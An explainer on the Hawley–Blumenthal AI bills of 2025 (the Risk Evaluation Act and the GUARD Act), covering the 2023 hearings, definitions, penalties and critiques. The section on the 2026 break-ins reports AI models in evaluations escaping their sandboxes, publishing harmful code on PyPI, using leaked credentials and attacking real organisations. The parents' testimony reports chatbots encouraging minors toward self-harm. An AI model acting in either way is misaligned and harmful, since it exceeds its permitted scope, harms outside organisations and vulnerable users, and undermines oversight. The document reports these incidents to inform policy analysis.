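# The Hawley–Blumenthal AI bills of 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the GUARD Act

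## What did Hawley and Blumenthal propose in 2023, and which bills followed?

In 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, led a series of Senate hearings on artificial intelligence. They also published a one-page plan for a general AI law, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" (the 2023 framework). Their two main AI bills, which continue this work, date from the autumn of 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, or the Risk Evaluation Act) would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme. The GUARD Act (S. 3062) would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

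The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearings. Democrats held the Senate majority in 2023, so Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. A subcommittee can summon witnesses but cannot make law, and Blumenthal presented the hearings from the start as preparation for bills. Both men had been attorneys general of their states, and both thought Congress had made a serious mistake by letting social media companies grow with almost no legal liability, a complaint they repeated at every hearing.

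### The hearings

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The hearing's main contribution to the framework was licensing, which would require developers to get a regulator's permission before building or releasing a system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested combining licences with tests for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham then asked each witness whether Congress should create an agency for AI. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, also said yes. Christina Montgomery of IBM said no. She wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to build on existing regulators, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence.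 The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records the exchange.

By the hearing of 25 July, Blumenthal had concluded that AI needed its own regulator. He saw agreement forming on licences for high-risk development, outside testing and audits, legal limits on certain uses, and transparency, including watermarks and data access for researchers. Most of these proposals reappeared in the framework six weeks later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focused on national security, warning that within two to three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps in producing biological weapons. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models and to require safety tests before release, but he cautioned that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed public money. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for licences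 for people and organisations, and his colleague Stuart Russell asked for an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. Hawley said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the session, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

The senators announced the framework on 8 September and put it before witnesses at the third hearing on 12 September, which tested the document more than it shaped it. Hawley asked Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, how the company knew the age of a child using its Bing chatbot. Smith thought the minimum age was 12 or 13 and said that Microsoft's checks typically involved a parent's permission, but he could not recall the details. Hawley replied that he doubted the chatbot had any enforceable check, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's third volume, *Oversight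 of A.I.* (2025), records. Two years later, age verification (checking a user's age by evidence stronger than the user's own statement) became a central requirement of the GUARD Act.

### The five parts of the framework

The framework fits on one page, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal published. It has five headings.

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system run by a new, independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or if their models were used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would track the effects of AI on employment. It would have strict conflict-of-interest rules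 to prevent its staff from coming to serve the industry. The senators also suggested giving state attorneys general a role in enforcement.

**Legal accountability for harms.** The oversight body and private citizens could sue AI companies whose systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harms. Congress would make clear that AI is not covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms that had already appeared: sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.

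**National security and international competition.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations.

**Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to be told they were dealing with an AI. Providers would watermark deepfakes or use other technical means to identify them. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

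To protect consumers and children, the 2023 proposal would require companies that use AI for consequential decisions to disclose that use and offer human review. It would also give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data and set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

The one-page blueprint left a great deal open, and Blumenthal invited criticism for that reason, but some of the gaps concerned the hardest questions. The senators named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, but gave no measure of size or capability for judging later models. They wrote of registering in one sentence and licensing in the next, although a licensing authority can refuse applicants and a register only records who is building what. The blueprint didn't specify whether the body could turn down an applicant, whether a developer would need permission before training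 a model or only before releasing it, or what would follow from a failed test. It set no standard of fault for liability, so a court could not have told from it whether a careful company would still have to pay. It also proposed limits for children without specifying an age or describing the limits.

The term "safety brakes" had no settled meaning. The framework lists notice and human review as examples, while Smith used nearly the same term on 12 September to mean something closer to a circuit breaker, a means of shutting off an AI system that runs an electrical grid or a water supply. The framework does not mention openly released models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, although Bengio had told the senators in July that governments should stop further releases of large ones. Licences and export bans are hard to apply to a model that is already public.

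### Reception

Industry was friendlier than might be expected, given that companies would face a licence requirement. In written testimony reproduced in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step". At the hearing he compared a licence for an advanced model to a driving licence. His support shows that a very large developer could accept the scheme, but it is weaker evidence about small firms, for whom audits and compliance staff are a heavier burden. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less supportive. He accepted enhanced licensing in high-risk sectors where necessary, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He also argued that national rules would not work without international cooperation, because no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. Nvidia also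 had a commercial stake, since export controls apply to its products.

The strongest practical objection concerned expertise. Anna Lenhart, who once led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the senators' decision to act without waiting for another commission. But she doubted that one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in self-driving cars, health care and housing, according to IDDP's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License*. Smith's partial answer was that the Food and Drug Administration should keep approving drugs and learn to assess AI itself, while a central agency dealt with the most advanced models. That is sensible, but it makes dividing authority between the central agency and other regulators the main drafting task, and the framework includes only an instruction to cooperate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,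 made the related point that Congress had to define the key terms before it could license AI firms properly.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the opposite criticism. He told the subcommittee that audits, assessments and certifications are "half measures", necessary but easy for companies to turn into box-ticking, and he wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. His criticism applies to the licensing heading, whose conditions are mostly procedures of this kind. It applies less to the liability heading, because a right to sue does not depend on whether a company has completed them.

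The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged lawmakers to require licenses for models like GPT-4. The technology blog Techdirt, in *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up*, saw the framework mainly as a means of government control.

### From framework to bills

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators did not introduce a comprehensive bill, but before and after the framework they introduced separate bills that each covered part of the subject.

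The earliest bill was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which Hawley introduced on 14 June 2023 with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would have removed Section 230 as a defence wherever a claim involved an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI, while keeping the separate protection for services that take down objectionable material in good faith. Altman had told Graham in May that OpenAI did not claim Section 230 protection. The R Street think tank's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* predicted that the bill could stop a digital revolution before it began. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reported that a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned Senate leaders of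 harm to free expression and content moderation. Their worry has some basis in the wording, because "use" could cover an ordinary website that had merely added an AI feature.

The Senate referred S. 1993 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which never held a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills never get that far. On the floor, a bill can pass at once by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Otherwise it needs floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) recounts that Hawley asked for unanimous consent on 13 December 2023 and that Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. S. 1993 expired in January 2025, as all unenacted bills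 do at the end of a two-year Congress.

The new Congress that met that month had a Republican majority in the Senate, so Republicans took over the chairmanships. Hawley became chairman of other subcommittees. In July 2025, he held a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on AI companies' use of copyrighted works, according to IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies’ Use of Copyrighted Works* (2025). The 2025 bills therefore continue the two senators' partnership but are not formal products of the subcommittee that held the 2023 hearings.

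On 21 July 2025, less than a week after the copyright hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367). It would let people sue any company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent, including to train a generative AI system. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a winning plaintiff could recover the largest of actual damages, triple the profits from the misuse, or $1,000, plus punitive damages. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) judged that the bill would make fair use, the copyright exception AI companies chiefly rely on, effectively meaningless. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, cosponsored the bill three days after its introduction. It went to the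 Judiciary Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*.

The two larger bills followed within about three months. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. On 28 October, Hawley presented the GUARD Act at a press conference with Blumenthal and three other cosponsors, Katie Britt, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves joined them (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). All three bills of 2025 belong to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027.

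## What would the Risk Evaluation Act require of AI developers?

Only the fourth section of the Risk Evaluation Act puts duties on companies. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers would have to provide what it needs for the tests. A developer that did not take part could not release its system. The 2023 framework proposed licences, but this bill would not require them.

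### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system," which it defines as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

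A covered developer is any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run is enough, so the duties can begin before a model exists. But the threshold refers to a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company preparing its first large run has no such system yet, so a court would have to decide whether planned computing counts. California avoided this problem in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which counts the computing power a developer "has used, or intends to use", as reproduced by the California Department of Technology.

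The bill doesn't define "substantially modifies" and has no minimum company size. A start-up that adapted an openly released model above the threshold could become a covered developer, with the same duties as the company that built the model, even if it had never seen the original training data. California's law has a separate category for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

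To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts as deployment, but running the model inside the company does not, even if the company uses it for months to write code or design the next model.

### The duties and the fine

Each covered developer must participate in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the materials and information needed to run it. These may include the AI system's underlying code, training data and weights, the software that runs the system, and details of its training and architecture. The bill bars anyone who has not met these duties from deploying an advanced AI system.

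Violators would be fined at least $1,000,000 for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. The bill doesn't specify which official would bring a case or by what procedure.

Suppose a company trains a 500-billion-parameter model on about 67 trillion tokens, using 2 × 10^26 operations. If it releases the model and stays out of the programme for 30 days, it owes at least $1 million a day, or $30 million. The fine also applies to refusing to take part, even before release, so if the company had already refused during 100 days of training, the minimum could rise to $130 million. A competitor that trains a model of the same size on 30 trillion tokens uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations. It owes nothing, regardless of what its model can do, and doesn't have to tell the department that the model exists.

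### The testing programme

The Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill sets no later start date for developers' duties, so companies could be required to join the program up to three months before it existed.

Once running, the programme would offer standardised, classified tests to measure how likely a given system is to cause an adverse AI incident. That term covers loss of control, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (an AI system's deception of its designers or operators), and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, as well as attempts at any of these. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, the programme would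 also arrange independent assessments by third parties. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks found, and staff would recommend protocols for containing them.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan, based on the test results, for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether oversight needs a new office, a new agency or more money. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

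If artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, the bill's most far-reaching clause requires the programme to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would have to write proposals, but the clause gives it no power to take over a company. "Superintelligence" usually means ability far beyond the human level, but the bill's definition can also cover an AI that only matches people across most tasks, if it can work autonomously for long stretches and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill doesn't specify who would judge whether such a system was likely.

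### No pass mark

Some early press coverage described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria", and that the daily fine was for operating without "government clearance". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* was more accurate, reporting that developers would have to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market.

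The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require the department to approve a model before release. It bans deployment only if the developer has not participated in the evaluation program or supplied the required materials. The developer receives a report of the test results, but the findings have no legal consequences. A company could learn from the department that its model readily helped users to attack a power grid, and lawfully release the model the next day. The bill also does not require the department to finish testing before the model is released.

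The scheme could become stricter in practice because the bill never defines "participate". The department might insist that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, in which case slow testing would delay a release. A developer could reply that Congress could have included a waiting period but did not, and that seems the better reading of the current wording.

### The weakness of the compute threshold

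A compute threshold is attractive mainly because operations are easier to count than dangers. The count is a good guide to capability only while better models need more computing, and figures from Anthropic weaken that link. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would treat those models like the competitor's model in the example above.

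Most of the 2026 models fall below the threshold even when all stages of training are counted. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks well. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 and expressly includes the later stages, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). S. 2938 has no such rule. The later stages matter a good deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But Anthropic's compute figures already include this later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, so counting it would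 not raise them.

Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 operations and that several Opus models did not. He was estimating as an outsider, but the Energy Department might also have to rely on estimates, or on companies to identify themselves, because the bill doesn't require developers to report how much computing they use.

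When a lower threshold of 10^25 was under discussion in November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic would rather combine measures of what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does itself. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that concern the senators, but a regulator can apply them only after testing a model, so it still needs a simpler rule for deciding which models to test.

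The bill lets the Secretary propose a new definition, which could replace the compute count. The new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which means both chambers must pass the resolution and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. This requirement is a reasonable protection because it keeps an agency from extending a million-dollar daily fine to new companies on its own authority. But it also slows corrections. Training methods change within months, and the bill includes no fast-track procedure, so a correction would face the same obstacles in the Senate as any other bill. California's legislature also kept the final decision for itself, but it requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. The federal bill doesn't require the Secretary to consider changes at all.

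### The 2026 break-ins

Several incidents in 2026 offer a test of what the bill would do. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to analysts at the California State Assembly, two models in a cybersecurity evaluation found a previously unknown flaw in the software linking their environment to the internet. The models guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into parts of its production systems. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

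In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. The company had set its models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the main public library of software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

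The ban on deployment would have mattered little to these events, because they happened in evaluations that Anthropic runs before release. A lawyer might argue that giving an outside testing partner access to a model counts as deployment, but even then a developer enrolled in the programme would not have broken any rule. It is also uncertain which of the models the Act would have covered. If the outside estimates are right, Mythos 5 was above the threshold and the two Opus models were below it.

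The duty to participate is more useful here, since it applies before release. The behaviour falls within the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended. Government red teams could have looked for it, but it is doubtful that they would have found it, because Anthropic's own audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope. When the company later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Testers who used such an exercise would have learned a great deal, and the staff of a federal programme that collected cases from several companies would have been more likely to think of one.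 However, the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so even these figures are an uncertain guide to behaviour on real systems.

The bill defines an adverse AI incident in detail but never requires a developer to report one, so the Energy Department would have had no right to be told after the event. The Secretary could request information, but would first have to suspect that something had happened. Anthropic itself found the first three cases only by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and that search missed the January incident. A reporting duty would thus have depended on the company's own monitoring, as well as on how the duty was worded. SB 53 does require reports, but California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

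Anthropic believes that simply cutting the test environments off from the internet, as planned, would have prevented all of its incidents. Under S. 2938, the department would recommend containment protocols, but developers could ignore them. California officials went further in November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out proposals for binding standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

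### Arguments over the design

Hawley defended the bill as "common-sense testing and oversight" that would leave Congress and the public better informed. An early critic, writing in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), accepted that the bill gives the Energy Department no direct authority over AI systems but called it a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to turn into active regulation. The description is fair, because a company that must surrender its weights or pay $1 million a day is regulated in any ordinary sense. Active regulation is less certain to follow, because the programme expires after seven years and any licensing system would need a new law. Still, the bill requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, so opponents of licensing have good reason to see it as a first step.

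The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is broad enough to include any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that wrote 120 words when its operator had set a limit of 100 would qualify. Such an incident carries no penalty, but if a later law attached penalties to the definition, companies could be punished for trivial incidents. The definition could also make the data less useful. If almost every system has loss-of-control incidents every day, measuring their likelihood will not inform Congress unless the department separates the serious incidents from the trivial ones.

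Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, and a government copy would give thieves and foreign intelligence services a second target. The bill makes the testing classified but sets no security standard for storing weights and no deadline for deleting them. Existing law does make it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and the Secretary can request only what the programme needs. The department could more safely test a model on the developer's own computers, but the bill doesn't require this.

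Government testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The test gave the model internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Chemical Facility Security News also pointed out that the bill provides no new money. Congress could fund the programme in a separate law, as it often does, but the 90-day deadline makes this awkward. Expert red teams are expensive, and a department without such teams might reduce participation to filling in forms. Because the ban on deployment depends only on participation, a developer could then release a system just by completing the forms.

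The bill's choice of the Energy Department is also open to argument. When the senators introduced the bill, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing AI under voluntary agreements with developers, but the bill doesn't mention it. The case for the Energy Department rests on its national laboratories, which have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. These strengths suit tests for weapons risks and attacks on infrastructure, but they are much less relevant to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, which the programme would also have to assess. The bill has no provision for sharing that work with the Commerce Department or any other part of government.

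## What would the GUARD Act change for chatbot companies, minors and adults?

The GUARD Act responds to harm that parents say chatbots have done to their children. Three parents testified before Hawley's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on 16 September 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill six weeks later. At the hearing, Blumenthal told the parents that the 2023 framework might cover AI in general, but that their accounts warranted "action on its own as a separate issue", according to the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

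### What the parents alleged and what courts have decided

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. She testified that its chatbots engaged him in sexual role play, posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist, and never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said that chatbots on the same app encouraged her autistic son to harm himself and turned him against his family. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who died at 16, first used ChatGPT for homework. By Raine's count, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times over about six months, six times as often as Adam did.

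Records of the conversations are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they don't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. No court has decided that question in Garcia's case. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her lawsuit go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but it took her allegations as true, as courts must at that stage. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others, and the filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported. The court then dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

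The claims against OpenAI were still open in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### How many minors use AI companions

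Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the senators that three in four teenagers "are already using" AI companions. When Senator Dick Durbin asked him to repeat the figure, he said that three in four "have used" them, a weaker claim that is closer to the data. His group's 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 found that 72% had tried a companion at least once and about half used one regularly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn about named products and found that 64% used chatbots of some kind, but only 9% used Character.AI. Estimates of companion use therefore depend heavily on whether they include teenagers who confide in ChatGPT, and it is similarly difficult to tell whether the bill would count such use.

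Neither survey can show that companions harm anyone. Lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, or something else may cause both, and a survey that questions people only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine also tested products directly, using accounts registered to fictional 14-year-olds. Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations, even where the messages contained obvious references to suicide. That is evidence that the product was badly made, but it doesn't measure the effect on real children. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association testified that friendships in adolescence predict health and income decades later, and he worried that chatbots were displacing them. He said, when asked about long-term effects, that the technology was so new that much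 more research was needed.

### The two versions of the bill

The Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text when it approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains both versions, which differ substantially.

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must open an account and verify age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
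| Test for an AI companion | What the chatbot is designed to encourage | How the chatbot behaves |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces", whatever the user's age | Chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

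Some news reports continued to describe the old version of the bill. K-12 Dive's report on the committee's vote, for instance, cited that version's $100,000 fine and age checks for all chatbot users.

The bill defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as any service that accepts open-ended input, in ordinary language or other forms such as images, and gives adaptive answers that are not fully scripted. It exempts a service that is limited to contextualised replies and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose, such as a shop's returns assistant. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in one of two ways. The first is to show persistent affection or attachment, or to engage in exchanges in which the user makes emotional disclosures. The second is to keep a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, a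 fictional character or a "social entity", a term the bill leaves undefined.

Companies would have to bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions, even with a parent's consent. To check that a user is an adult, a company could use government identification, or age information held by a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store if it came from verified identification. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult, which might include estimating age from a face, though the bill doesn't mention that. Typing in a birth date would not be enough.

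The disclosures apply to every chatbot, including those that need no age check. Each must say at the start of a conversation that it is an AI, and must not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It must also say, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a professional. The wording allows no exception for a general chatbot that a state has authorised to give medical advice. The committee dropped a requirement to remind users every half hour that the chatbot is not human, although Prinstein had told the senators that children needed such reminders throughout a conversation.

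### The new crimes and who enforces the rules

The bill would create two federal offences that apply to all chatbots. One covers making a chatbot publicly available when it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically. The other covers a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The penalty is a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, with no prison term.

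Prosecutors would have to prove the company knew what its chatbot was doing or acted "with reckless disregard". The bill doesn't define the phrase, which in criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A company that received complaints like Jane Doe's and changed nothing would fairly clearly meet that standard, but one that never looked for the problem would be harder to convict. The offence therefore gives companies some reason to avoid testing their products.

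In the October text, the second offence covered encouragement, which describes much of what the parents reported. The narrower April text would require a prosecutor to show that the chatbot solicited, induced or coerced the child, and a company could argue that sympathetic replies to a suicidal teenager do none of these.

The US Attorney General could sue companies that break the age-check, disclosure and companion rules, seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. If a court treated each unverified account as a violation, 1,000 accounts could cost a company as much as $250 million. State attorneys general could sue only for injunctions, and families would gain no new right to sue. State laws that protect users at least as well as the Act does would remain in force.

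### A teenager and an adult

Suppose a 16-year-old and an adult each ask a general-purpose assistant for help with an essay. Under the April text, the company can let both use it without an account or an age check, but must give both the same notices. Under the October text, both would have had to create accounts and prove their ages first.

The adult and the 16-year-old then try a companion app that offers a virtual girlfriend. Both need accounts, and the company must verify that each user is an adult. The adult can get in by showing a driving licence or using an app store account that was opened with one, but the company must check again periodically. The company must refuse the 16-year-old, even if a parent agrees. If the two already had accounts when the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, the company would have to freeze each account until its user proved they were an adult.

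The assistant is harder to classify if the teenager confides in it every night and it answers like a friend. It could then meet the definition of a companion, because the exchanges involve emotional disclosures and simulate an emotional interaction. The definition applies to the chatbot rather than to individual conversations, so if the assistant is a companion for one user, it is arguably a companion for everyone. The company would then have to check the age of an adult who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

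A company could respond by training its assistant to show no attachment, or by putting a warmer version behind an age check. Either might have helped Adam Raine, whose father testified that ChatGPT had described itself as "still your friend". His case was one of the three that prompted the companion ban, and the ban would not have covered it without the broad definition that critics dislike, since a narrower one that clearly excluded general-purpose assistants would have left out ChatGPT.

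The criminal provisions would also give a company that wanted to offer erotic conversation to adults a strong reason to verify ages, even on a general-purpose assistant, where the bill would not require it. The company could hardly deny knowing that many of the assistant's users are minors.

### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the definitions in the October wording were broad enough to cover search-engine summaries, research tools and customer service systems. The definition of a chatbot has barely changed since then, so an AI search tool may still have to display the notices, but under the amendment it would no longer have to check anyone's age unless it is also a companion. That answers the most serious part of the complaint but doesn't settle which chatbots count as companions. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from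 interacting with AI* reported after the vote that civil liberties and privacy groups considered the language too broad.

Companies also have an interest in where this boundary falls. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. Vague definitions are a problem for small firms without lawyers, but the largest firms can draft precise definitions that exempt their own products.

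The main drawback for adults is the loss of anonymity. People tell AI companions about their sexuality, marriages and illnesses, and some would stop if they had to show identification first. The bill requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit, keep it no longer than necessary and never share or sell it. These rules are sensible but have two weak points. A company may keep data for as long as it needs to "maintain compliance", and because it must re-verify users, it has a reason to keep some. The bill also lets companies hire outside firms to check ages but forbids them to transfer the data to any other entity, so the outside firm would have to collect the documents itself and return only a yes or no.

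The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes both age checks for all users and chatbot bans for all minors. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that forcing chatbots to collect more personal information is a backwards way of protecting children. The paper instead proposes a "child flag" that parents would set once on a child's device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to detect the flag and block the child, and adults would not have to show identification. The GUARD Act also allows checks through a phone's operating system, but only if the user has shown identification to the system's provider.

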